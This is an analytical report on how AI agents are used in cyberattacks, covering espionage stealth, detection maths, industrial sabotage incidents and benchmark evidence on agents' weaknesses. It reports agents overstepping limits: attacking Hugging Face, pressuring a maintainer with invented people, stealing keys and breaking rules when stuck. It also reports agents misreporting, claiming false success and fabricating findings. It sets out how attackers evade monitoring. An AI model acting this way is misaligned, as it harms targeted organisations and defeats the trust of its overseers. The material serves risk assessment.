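Attackers can also have a model write misleading code before they release the malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group found such code in two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, used in Russian-linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations. LONGSTREAM contains harmless-looking administrative code, including 32 checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time. CANFAIL contains comments that point out which blocks of code it never uses, apparently written by the model to explain the decoys to the programmer.

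### Running a model on the victim's machines

An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately has no developer account to lose, and running it on the victim's hardware also avoids paying for machines. In September 2026, Google's researchers said that hackers linked to China were installing models on cloud networks they had broken into, which made their activity harder to detect, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). The hackers also use the victims' computing power and reduce outside monitoring, according to Ticong's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (2026).

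A model running inside Tarnbeck's cloud account could sort the company's documents without sending any of them to an AI provider, so neither the provider nor a device monitoring Tarnbeck's outgoing traffic would detect the requests. But a large model needs expensive chips, which show up on the bill, and a small one is less capable. Help Net Security reports that thieves who steal computing power or model access for profit have in some cases run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. A spy would have to use far less to stay hidden for long.

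One of the groups is probably UNC6508, because International Business Times lists that name among its article's keywords. UNC6508 is a Chinese-linked espionage group that was active in American and Canadian research institutions between September 2023 and November 2025. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* reports that the group stole data for more than a year before anyone detected it. The group entered through flaws in REDCap, a program for surveys and research databases, and used its own malware to steal employees' logins. It then set up automatic forwarding to a Gmail account for any email that contained one of nearly 150 names, addresses and search terms.

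The forwarding suited espionage because the victims' own mail system sent the messages out. The intruders didn't need to sign in each week and search mailboxes, so they left fewer traces. The Straits Times' account mentions no use of AI in this campaign, and matching emails against a list of search terms doesn't require it. A local model could in principle improve on the list by reading each message and forwarding only the valuable ones, which would reduce how much email left the network. UNC6508's campaign is a useful standard for comparing agents because it shows how little activity a long espionage operation may need.

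### Speed against stealth

GTIG judged in November 2026 that current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch, though GTIG expects them to become stealthier as the tools and models improve. ARTEX's traffic, for example, is noisy. In one case the framework produced 27 recorded events in 23 seconds, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. No person works that fast, so the speed can reveal the agent.

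An operator can remove this trace by adding pauses, and the agent would still be cheap to run against many targets. But pauses don't hide an action that looks wrong at any speed, such as an account in the sales department trying to open every server in the factory. To avoid standing out in this way, the agent has to take fewer actions and choose them more carefully.

Attackers may also be noisy because they have little reason to hide. Several of these frameworks began as penetration-testing tools, whose legitimate users have permission to attack and may have no reason to hide. Criminals often don't need to hide for long either. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told Infosecurity Magazine that they will move towards attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". Noisy attacks by these users are therefore weak evidence of how quiet an agent could be if its operator wanted to stay hidden.

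In a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks, according to Kaspersky, the security firm that investigated it. They then deployed an agent through the open-source framework CyberStrikeAI. Help Net Security reports that the agent set up persistent access and examined the first machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved between machines, stole credentials and exported a database in less than an hour.

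The model ran on the attackers' server. The program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received, so it would look like an ordinary implant to antivirus software. As far as the published timeline shows, the attackers, not the model, decided to stay quiet for two weeks, though they may instead have been busy elsewhere.

Agents also have to keep their operators' systems hidden. The agent that exposed its files to Unit 42 had set up a file server incorrectly, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). The mistake revealed the operator's tools, session logs and choice of targets.

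AI can help attackers hide in other ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the Chinese-linked group APT27 use Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relays, which disguise where an attack comes from. In an influence campaign, a contractor planned to have models browse from new social media accounts until the accounts looked normal. A spy could similarly use a model to imitate an employee's working day, though somebody might notice the extra activity.

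### How long agents have stayed hidden

Recent intrusions that involved agents, or probably did, were detected quickly. Three South Korean banks took between 15 and 68 hours to detect the thefts of October 2026, and AISI's security team noticed misbehaviour by AISI's own agents after three days. Mandiant's median detection time for intrusions in 2025 was 14 days, and 122 days for espionage.

This comparison may make agents look easier to catch than they are, because the figures leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed. The FBI dates the first attacks with ARTEX to August 2026 or earlier, so few of them could have lasted 122 days when it issued its alert in mid-November. If some ARTEX users were as quiet as typical spies, most of their victims would not yet have noticed them.

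The tests of offensive ability can't show whether an agent would remain hidden for months, because even Zero Energy had no security team and its median runs took less than two days. To measure that, researchers would need a network with realistic daily activity, defenders who investigate what they see, and a test that runs for weeks or convincingly simulates that much time.

### What detection does to repeated attempts

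A simple model shows why detection matters to an attacker who can retry. Suppose an agent tries to break into Tarnbeck, and each try succeeds with probability p. If a try fails, Tarnbeck detects it with probability d and shuts the agent out for good. If Tarnbeck doesn't detect the failed try, the agent tries again.

The chance that a try fails unnoticed is (1 − p)(1 − d). The agent can succeed on the first try, on the second after one unnoticed failure, on the third after two, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the probability that it eventually succeeds:

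P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Chance that Tarnbeck catches a failure | Eventual success if p = 0.1 | If p = 0.3 | If p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 81% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 46% | 89% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 80% |

Without detection, even a poor agent eventually gets in if it can keep trying. Detection greatly reduces the chance of a break-in when the agent fails often, because each failure is a chance to catch it. It helps much less against an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, which rarely needs a second try. Catching failed attempts will therefore protect companies less than it does now if the best models become more reliable.

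In the model, p and d stay the same on every try. An agent that learns from its failures would do better than the table shows, while staff who have seen one strange event may watch more closely and catch the next. If Tarnbeck has no weakness the agent can find, p is zero and retrying achieves nothing. The agent in the model also has an unlimited budget, and a caught attacker never returns, although a real one could come back from another address or through a supplier.

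For a spy, the most important assumption is that defenders never notice a success. In reality, they can discover an intruder on any later day. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage would correspond to a daily chance of

1 − 0.5^(1/122) ≈ 0.57%

At that rate, about 13% of intruders would stay hidden for a year, and under 2% for the two years that the spy wants to spend reading Tarnbeck's bids. The true daily chance of detection is probably lower, because the median covers only intrusions that somebody discovered.

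If an agent's frequent visits doubled the daily chance of discovery, the median time to discovery would fall to about 61 days, and under 2% of intrusions would last a year. If the agent could do the same work with half the original risk, the median would rise to about 244 days, and roughly 35% would last a year.

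## Disrupting services and industrial equipment

### How sabotage differs from theft

An attacker who wants to stop a waterworks that uses Tarnbeck's pumps has to cause a physical effect and keep it going until it does harm, whereas a thief who wants Tarnbeck's customer records only has to copy them.

A waterworks has office computers for email and bills, known as IT, and separate systems that control its pumps and valves, known as operational technology (OT). The OT includes programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch machines on and off according to a stored program. An attacker who starts in the office systems has to reach the controllers, work out what each one does, and cause an effect that neither the operators nor the safety equipment stops in time.

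*PLCBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents on real controllers, points out that an attacker who reaches a controller can send a valid command and still achieve nothing. The command may change a value that doesn't matter to the process, the controller's own program may overwrite the new value, or the effect may not last.

Suppose an intruder switches off the pump that fills a town's reservoir, and the reservoir holds enough water for eight hours. To cut off the town's water, the intruder has to keep the pump off for all eight hours while people try to restart it. Residents won't notice anything if the controller checks the water level every minute and restarts the pump, and they will still have water if an operator restarts it by hand after two hours. Wrecking a machine can take much less time, but the attacker has to know what would wreck that particular machine.

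Shutting down an online service, such as Tarnbeck's ordering system, requires administrator rights but none of this engineering. Tarnbeck can also restore the system if it has clean backups, whereas it would have to repair or replace a broken pump.

### The shortage of engineering knowledge

Kaspersky's industrial security team reviewed roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), only a handful reached the machinery, and the results of those attacks depended mainly on how well the attacker understood the machinery.

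At an Israeli food producer, an intruder held valves open in the refrigeration system until liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but fewer attackers knew which valve positions would destroy a compressor.

ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, cannot carry out its attack because its developer lacked that engineering skill. The security firm Darktrace found that a mistake in the malware's check of its target makes it delete itself before it attacks. Even without this mistake, the function meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure would only add text to a settings file. The part that spreads the malware on USB sticks works, so the developer could handle the ordinary programming.

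A language model could in principle fill this gap, because it is trained on a great deal of engineering text and can process a plant's manuals in minutes. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers research in which Claude could help develop attack strategies against PLCs that water utilities use. But developing a strategy against a controller is still some way from causing lasting damage to a plant. *CritBench* (2026), a set of 81 tasks on the digital equipment of electrical substations, makes a similar distinction. Most of its easier tasks involve finding equipment and collecting information from it, while those that require changing the physical process are among the harder ones.

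### Cooling Tower

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, tests whether a model can carry out such an attack from start to finish. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Claude Mythos Preview failed the range in April 2026. It had got stuck in the office-IT sections, so the AI Security Institute warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. In May, a newer checkpoint finished the range in three of ten attempts. The improvement may therefore have come largely from better hacking of ordinary computers.

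AISI's May post doesn't say whether, in the successful runs, the model worked out how the controllers behaved and manipulated them, or took over an ordinary computer that already had permission to give them orders. The first method would be evidence of industrial skill, while the second would be more relevant to office networks. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

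Like AISI's other ranges at the time, Cooling Tower had no defenders, so no operator would notice a strange reading and switch to manual control. The Astra models later succeeded on Zero Energy, but it is a Windows network, so that result doesn't show how they would perform against industrial equipment.

### Attempts against water utilities

The best-documented real attempt is the one on the water utility in Monterrey, by an attacker with no known industrial experience. Dragos studied 350 files and other traces from the attack, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's models analysed the collected data and wrote output in Spanish. OpenAI said the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from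 the compromised systems, and that it had banned the accounts.

WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude recognised, on its own, that one system was a gateway to the industrial side and probably an important target. An attacker looking for office data might have overlooked it. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and listed default and known passwords to try. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any control system.

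The attacker never got as far as the pumps, so the attack doesn't show whether Claude could have told them what to do there. Rahul Powar, who runs the security firm Red Sift, told WaterWorld that such tools lower the barrier to entry "almost to zero". That may be nearly true of attempting to attack a utility, but this attempt failed.

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, the FBI and three other agencies warned that attackers were using AI against Siemens programmable logic controllers in US critical infrastructure. John Watters of the security firm iCounter, quoted in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, says the advisory describes attackers who find exposed controllers through internet scanning services, then use AI to write exploit scripts and disguise them as monitoring tools. The advisory is better evidence than a laboratory test would be that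 attackers are using AI to target controllers directly. However, it mentions equipment damage and safety incidents only as things such attacks "could lead to".

The agencies didn't name the attackers. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes a separate series of attacks on American water systems that summer, which officials suspected Iran-linked groups of carrying out. The advisory doesn't establish that Iranian hackers used AI to attack waterworks.

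Watters also points out that a small utility may have one IT person who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Such a utility may not respond before damage occurs. In the reservoir example, the operator had eight hours to restart the pump, but that time helps only if somebody notices the pump has stopped.

### The French refrigeration attack

On the night of 11 October 2026, refrigerators and freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets heated up. Attackers had changed the settings of central refrigeration controllers and triggered long defrost cycles. Jeremy Beziaud, who manages an Intermarché in Normandy, found freezers at 40°C the next morning, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. He threw away €3,000 worth of food, but his equipment was running again later that day.

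Intermarché and its Netto brand counted at least 300 affected shops, Coopérative U more than 100 and Carrefour 80. Together these fit an early official estimate of about 500. The economy minister later told parliament that the attack had affected around 700 sites. Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* describes these 700 sites as distribution centres, while The Business Times describes them as stores. They were probably stores, given the retailers' counts.

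The owner of Intermarché expected to lose several million euros. A loss of €3 million across 300 shops would average €10,000 each, so Beziaud's shop may have lost less than average. Paris prosecutors said the attack had also caused fires. Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food* reports that Intermarché's owner knew of no fires at its own shops, although some shops reportedly had smoke from overheating equipment.

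This attack avoided most of the difficulties of sabotage, and Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv, said a 15-year-old could have done it. Because the controllers were connected to the internet to let contractors check temperatures remotely, the attackers may not have needed to cross an office network. They also needed little engineering knowledge, because defrosting is a normal function that warms the equipment. The attack began at night, when presumably few people were near the freezers, so the warming lasted long enough to spoil food.

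As of 13 October, the authorities had not identified the attackers or how they got in, according to Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack*. Investigators also hadn't confirmed which flaw the attackers used. The supermarket chain E. Leclerc told AFP that the attack had hit one of its refrigeration suppliers, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026), so the attackers may have reached some shops through that supplier. No group had publicly claimed the attack by 22 October.

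There is no published evidence that AI played a part in the attack. Rediff News' *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets* describes AI's role as unclear. It also quotes Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who suggested that the attack could have been an AI lab's experiment gone wrong. He compared it to an incident in which OpenAI breached an Australian health department's website. The Hugging Face intrusion makes such an accident conceivable, but nothing published connects any lab to the French supermarkets. The attack was simple enough that a person could have done it without AI, though an agent could also have repeated the same steps at hundreds of shops.

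### The outage at the Department for Work and Pensions

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected unusual activity on the evening of Thursday 26 November 2026 and took its systems offline at 9 p.m. The next day, people couldn't make new claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, but regular payments continued. Cybernews' *UK government's benefits system taken offline after cyber incident* reports that officials ruled out ransomware and ruled out that any money had been moved.

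On the Saturday, the Department for Work and Pensions confirmed a deliberate attack, which it called an "attempt to gain unauthorized access", according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). This wording leaves open whether the attempt succeeded. In early December, the department said in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* that Universal Credit's online platform was running again and that it had no evidence of customer data loss.

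The department caused the outage itself. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, said "we did the right thing by taking our systems down", according to LBC's *'Serious cyber incident' forced DWP to take down online systems*. That was probably sensible, since leaving a possible intruder connected to the records of millions of people could have been much worse. But the length of the outage is a poor measure of what the attackers could do, and they may have only wanted data.

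The claim that AI was involved comes from the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. His statement deserves some weight because he had presumably received briefings that the public hasn't seen. But he made it four days after the department detected the attack, and IBTimes UK notes that the government has named no tools or methods and that its assessment isn't a completed forensic finding. Engadget nevertheless treats AI involvement as established, calling the attack "an AI-powered hack".

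The noise that current agents make is less of a handicap in causing outages than in espionage, because defenders sometimes shut systems down as a precaution. An attacker who wants to stop Tarnbeck's ordering system may only need to set off an alarm, since Tarnbeck might switch the system off while it investigates. The Dutch supermarket chain Albert Heijn shut down systems at several distribution centres after an attempted attack in October, and ConnectWise suspended its backup service after the theft of its credential.

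### Outages and physical damage

Agents can probably already cause service outages. An agent that gains administrative control of a Windows network, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy, has the rights to switch off much of what runs on it. The National Cyber Security Centre has said that some of the AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 led to downtime. Coverage of its statement doesn't distinguish downtime that attackers intended from side effects and precautionary shutdowns, so it doesn't show how often agents cause outages on purpose.

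The evidence on physical damage is much weaker. The French attack caused confirmed physical harm, but it has not been confirmed that AI played a role. AI did have a confirmed role in the Monterrey attack, which caused no known physical harm. Cooling Tower shows that a model can finish a simulated industrial attack when no operator intervenes, but it doesn't show how much the model has to understand about the equipment.

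The risk also varies greatly by target. Each treatment plant has its own arrangement of pumps, chemicals and safety devices, so an attacker has to learn each one separately. Supermarket refrigeration uses the same few controllers in hundreds of shops. Some of these controllers are reachable from the internet, and they have a built-in function that ruins the stock if it runs too long. An agent that learned to misuse one such controller could try the same attack at every shop that has one, much as the Cairn agents tried 1,200 websites. If agents do cause large-scale physical damage, it is more likely to start with equipment like this than at a well-run waterworks.

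## Where agents still fall short

An agent that repeats one attack at hundreds of shops can do a lot of damage even if it fails at most of them, but an attacker targeting Tarnbeck in particular needs the agent to get through every step there. Agents have tended to fail in the same few ways, whether the goal was data, a backdoor or a pump controller. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models released in 2025, and newer models have overcome some of these weaknesses.

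### From one flaw to a whole network

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) tests agents on tasks that get harder in stages. The simplest tasks have one machine with one known flaw. A second group puts the flawed machine among several, some fully patched. In a third group, an agent can reach the flawed machine only through another machine. The last group protects the flaw with a web application firewall, which filters out malicious requests. The best of seven models in October 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41% on the simplest tasks, about 26% on each of the next two groups, and zero on the tasks with firewalls.

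In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an updated version on models available by the end of January 2026. The averages below come from their scores for ten models.

| Task | Number of tasks | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine with one flaw | 17 | 35% | 59% |
| Several machines, often including patched ones | 7 | 18% | 37% |
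| A chain of machines | 5 | 5% | 13% |
| A flaw behind a firewall | 3 | 10% | 33% |

The scores for chains must include credit for partial progress, because the lowest score above zero on five all-or-nothing tasks is 20%. No model finished the longest chain, which had three flaws across two connected networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took over the first machine but stalled when they had to move to the next. The firewall scores are unreliable because three models are listed at 33%, although according to the study's text no model passed any of these tasks.

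The scaffold made a large difference. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 27% on chains with a scaffold the researchers designed for the purpose, but only about 7% with an existing one, CAI. Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, scored 13% with CAI in 2026. If the chained tasks were similar in both years, the better scaffold raised scores more than the better model did.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues concluded that AI did not yet have the strategic reasoning to get through a complex, layered network. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step range, and by November both Astra models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The conclusion may have been too pessimistic even in February, since the researchers stopped each attempt at an attack chain after 150 actions, while AISI gave its agents up to 100 million tokens.

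### Believing that a step has worked

An agent gets information about a network only through the text its tools return, and that text can mislead. A program that searches one of Tarnbeck's servers for an administrator's password may run without error and find nothing. If the model interprets the lack of an error as success, it will plan its next steps around a password it doesn't have. It may detect the mistake only after the file server rejects several logins, which Tarnbeck can also see.

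Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, looked for such mistakes in a simulated Windows company network. They gave five models from late 2025 a foothold and asked them to read a protected file on another machine. The easier of two scenarios had nine tasks, while the harder one had ten and required more moves between machines. A second copy of each model judged the work, passing a task only if it saw evidence of completion.

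With a plan written by a human expert, three of the five models completed all nine tasks in the easier scenario. None completed more than six of the ten tasks in the harder one. These results are from the best of several runs, so a typical attempt completed fewer tasks.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own plan and spent 29 minutes on a single search for credentials. It found none, and the judge marked that task as failed, but the agent continued as if it had privileged access. It tried an old administrator password on other machines, failed to log in and never reached its target file.

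When models wrote their own plans, the number of tasks they completed was a poor guide to whether the attack worked. In one run without a human plan, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks but didn't get into the target. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of 20 tasks. It failed to find the administrator's credentials but still read the file by a different route.

Automatic checks can also pass exploits that don't work. SecHub's *Hacking using AI-written exploits* describes a 2026 academic study in which people reviewed exploits that an automated process had counted as successful and found that 71.5% were invalid. Some printed a success message without touching the target. An agent that keeps working until it sees a sign of success can meet that condition by producing the sign itself. Claude invented findings in the GTG-1002 campaign, which suggests that this weakness also affects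 real operations.

The Astra models' success on Zero Energy, where only one particular password hash counted, shows that they can avoid false beliefs, or recover from them, when there is a clear way to check them. Zero Energy didn't test claims that are harder to check, such as whether a stolen document is secret.

### The PHP exploits that didn't work

When two PHP flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell became public in October 2026, many people trusted a model's claim that it had exploited them. About ten hours after the news broke, Taylor (2026) wrote in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that GitHub already held thousands of supposed exploits (an impression, not a count) and that none worked against an ordinary PHP server. Taylor found that several relied on a test server that already had another serious flaw, so a person who let the model run the test would have seen a convincing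 record of a break-in.

Security professionals largely agreed, and dozens said that most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*).

The flaws were real. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 attacks that ran commands on his decoy servers, which were set up to make the attack easy. The security firm Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit that its chief executive said worked on normal configurations. The American cybersecurity agency CISA then added both flaws to its list of flaws known to be exploited, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that by about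 three weeks after the patch, there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

The main obstacle seems to have been adapting an exploit to each target. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tested this by giving five models a working exploit and asking them to adapt it to an isolated copy of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
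| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded in 6 hours 10 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | Worked on a local copy but not on the remote target after more than 20 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Never completed the first step |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Never completed the first step |

Hacktron reports on a single target and mentions no repeat attempts, so the order of the models means little. But the split between closed and open models suggests that the best closed models could do this work, while open models, which criminals can use without supervision, could not, at least in October 2026.

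Exploits that don't work still take up defenders' time, because somebody has to check them. Staff at the security firm VulnCheck review every exploit posted on GitHub. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they accepted about 51% as valid in recent years, but only about 45% in the part of 2026 before the PHP flaws. By mid-August they had reviewed over 17,800 exploits and write-ups from all sources, roughly 40% more per month than in 2025. The most common reason for rejecting a GitHub project was that it contained no exploit at all, and the second most common was that it contained fake AI-written code.

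Peterson also warns that many commercial security products use GitHub exploits in their risk ratings without checking them. Tarnbeck could then get an urgent warning about one flaw because 50 people had posted useless code for it, and delay patching a more dangerous one. *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025) pointed out that broken exploits can also spoil the rules defenders write to detect attacks. A rule based on a fake exploit may recognise the fake and miss the real attack.

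The volume of requests also made PHP attacks hard to interpret. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* counted about 250,000 requests in about 32 hours from tools named after the flaws. The senders of about a third of the traffic described it as defensive, but attackers could make the same claim. The security firms Sophos and Unit 42 publicly withdrew reports linking break-ins to the flaws.

Fake exploits did not cause all of the disruption. The Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution, and might have done so even if nobody had posted any code, because the flaws were critical and details had leaked before the patch.

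Defenders also can't count on junk exploits dominating for long. When a serious flaw called React2Shell became public in December 2025, AI-generated junk dominated the exploits on GitHub at first. VulnCheck found that this changed within about a day, when one person published a working exploit and other developers began to improve it.

### Losing track and getting stuck

When a scaffold shortens the record of a long intrusion to fit a model's context limit, the agent may repeat work or forget why it was on a machine. In the 2025 PACEbench tests, models from DeepSeek and Qwen often exceeded their context limits and stopped. Mamun and colleagues saw agents repeat steps instead of using the results they already had. In one run, GPT-5.1 used about 937,000 tokens and completed two of ten tasks. No task took more than 7,100 tokens, so over 90% of the total must have gone into surveying the network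 and planning.

Agents also get stuck on one approach. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 made 15 attempts to obtain one administrator's credentials and used about a fifth of the run's tokens on them without success. A model's next action depends on the text in its context, and after several failures that text is mostly variations on the same idea, which makes another variation more likely.

Agents that gave up sooner would sometimes fail at tasks they could have finished. In the same study, agents needed four attempts to prepare one machine and nine to install a remote-control program on another, but they eventually succeeded at both. The agent has to judge whether a failure came from a small error in the command or from a plan that can't succeed. It's reasonable to make four attempts if each fixes a different error, but not 15 that all end the same way.

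Newer models are much better at this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and still reached its goal. That is about 58 times as many tokens as the longest run Mamun and colleagues reported. The Astra models also designed experiments there, which is nearly the opposite of repeating a failed command.

But an agent that doesn't give up can cause its operator a different problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after many of them had received impossible tasks, and AISI's agent invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting its code. A spy inside Tarnbeck would not want an agent that tries every other way in when one is blocked. Mamun and colleagues use "loss of control" mainly for wasteful retries and unjustified assumptions, which are milder problems.

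### Choosing a target in a crowded network

In a test with one machine, the agent can safely assume that a flaw exists. Most machines at Tarnbeck have no flaw that the agent can use. If the agent finds nothing after an hour, it can't tell whether the machine is secure or the agent has missed something, so it has to decide when to move on.

In the 2025 PACEbench tests, several models could exploit a flaw on an isolated machine, but none did when that machine was one of several. *AgentCyberRange*, a June 2026 benchmark, has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. GPT-5.5 did best of six systems, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that began with a foothold inside a network. With more concrete hints, the rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%.

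The hints roughly doubled the model's success on web applications, so much of the difficulty lay in finding where to attack. The same model had a near-perfect record on AISI's longest puzzles, so a model can be very good at tasks with a known flaw and still miss most of the flaws in ordinary software.

Zero Energy's network was too small to show whether the Astra models have overcome this problem. Real attackers can partly avoid it by giving up early and moving on to another company, as the Cairn agents could.

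### Agents, professionals and beginners

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested agents and ten professionals in 2025 on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent came second overall and found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. It raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with programs that have to be used through a graphical interface. The result was impressive for 2025, but an attacker does more than find and report flaws, and does so without the owner's permission.

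PACEbench allows a rougher comparison with human practitioners. Its 17 single-flaw tasks came from practice platforms, where the share of practitioners who had solved each task ranged from 30% to 86%. Models generally did best on the tasks that most people could solve, though they did better on a few than the human results would suggest. Mamun and colleagues compared their agents to junior operators who need explicit instructions. That description fits the models of late 2025, but not the Astra models, which received only a goal in Zero Energy.

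Taylor thinks models misled people who didn't understand the PHP flaws into believing they had an exploit. An expert would have run the code against an unmodified server and found within minutes that it didn't work. If Taylor is right, AI helps beginners least where its output is hardest to check.

The PHP episode can't show how large that effect is, because nobody recorded how skilled the people who posted exploits were or what they could have done without a model. A controlled study would give beginners the same target and time, let a randomly chosen half use an agent, and count verified break-ins. It would also need to separate what the beginner contributed from what the agent could do alone. If the agent succeeds just as often alone, the beginner's skill no longer matters much.

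### What people still supply

People still choose an attack's goal, even in campaigns as automated as the one that used Cairn. The security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that the researchers who found the PHP flaws used an AI model to help, but a person decided where to look, based on a similar bug from 2004.

Attackers also need servers, accounts and access to models. Agents have done some of this work by stealing keys for their own model requests, but people set up those operations. People can also expose an operation by mistake, as operators did when they left their servers open to the internet.

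Agents may still depend on people most for making use of what they steal. A buyer for Tarnbeck's pump designs might take weeks to find, might be a police officer, and has to trust the seller. Hacktron hypothesizes that this partly explains why capable models haven't led to more break-ins. Stolen code and customer data are hard to sell, and criminals risk prison, whereas stolen AI keys and cryptocurrency are almost as good as money. The hypothesis fits the many recent attacks on AI software. It applies less to spies, who don't need to sell anything but still need someone to decide what to do with Tarnbeck's bids.

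| Gap | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a long chain of steps | Closed in tests | The Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run |
| Keeping track of long work | Closed in tests lasting up to about two days | Successful Zero Energy runs used tens of millions of tokens |
| False belief in success | Narrowed | The best models succeed where the result is easy to verify, but many AI-written exploits don't work |
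| Fixation on one approach | Narrowed | Newer models test alternatives, but some break rules when stuck |
| Choosing a target in a crowded network | Narrowed | Hints still doubled GPT-5.5's success on web applications |
| Obtaining servers and model access | Narrowed | Agents have stolen keys to pay for their own work, in operations that people set up |
| Working against staff who respond | Untested in AISI's ranges | Zero Energy had only automated protection |
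| Staying hidden for months | Untested in AISI's ranges | The median Zero Energy runs took less than two days |
| Choosing worthwhile goals | Untested in these benchmarks and ranges | The testers set the goal |
| Selling or using what was stolen | Untested in these benchmarks and ranges | The tests end at a flag, a file or control of a system |

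## From test results to an estimate of risk

An agent that no longer gets stuck or loses track is more capable, but capability is only part of risk. GPT-6.2 Astra is far better at hacking than DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, yet attackers who run ARTEX mostly use Flash. For now, a weak model that criminals can easily get may do more harm than one that beats it in every test.

### Threat models and expected harm

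A threat model describes how a particular kind of harm would happen. It specifies who attacks, which AI model they can use, whom they attack, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. A test such as Zero Energy helps estimate only how often attacks succeed, and only against targets that resemble the test network.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine threat models. They grade attackers from OC1, for amateurs, to OC5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In one scenario, OC2 attackers buy stolen credentials and use them to take data from companies. In another, OC5 attackers spy on targets such as governments and defence firms. For each scenario, the researchers estimate four factors and multiply them:

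H = N × A × p × L

H is the expected harm per year, N the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L the average loss from a success. For the hacker who used Cairn against shopping sites, N is 1, A was already more than 1,200 after about three weeks, and p was roughly 8%. But H can't be calculated even for this well-documented campaign, because Reuters couldn't establish what the agents took, which leaves L unknown.

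An attacker has to get through every necessary stage, so the success rate p is itself a product of the chances of getting through each one. At some stages, the attacker has more than one method to choose from. Suppose they have a 30% chance of entering Tarnbeck through the file-transfer server and a 50% chance with a stolen password. If they can try both and the chances are independent, they get in 65% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.5). If the first failure locks them out, their best chance is 50%, using the password.

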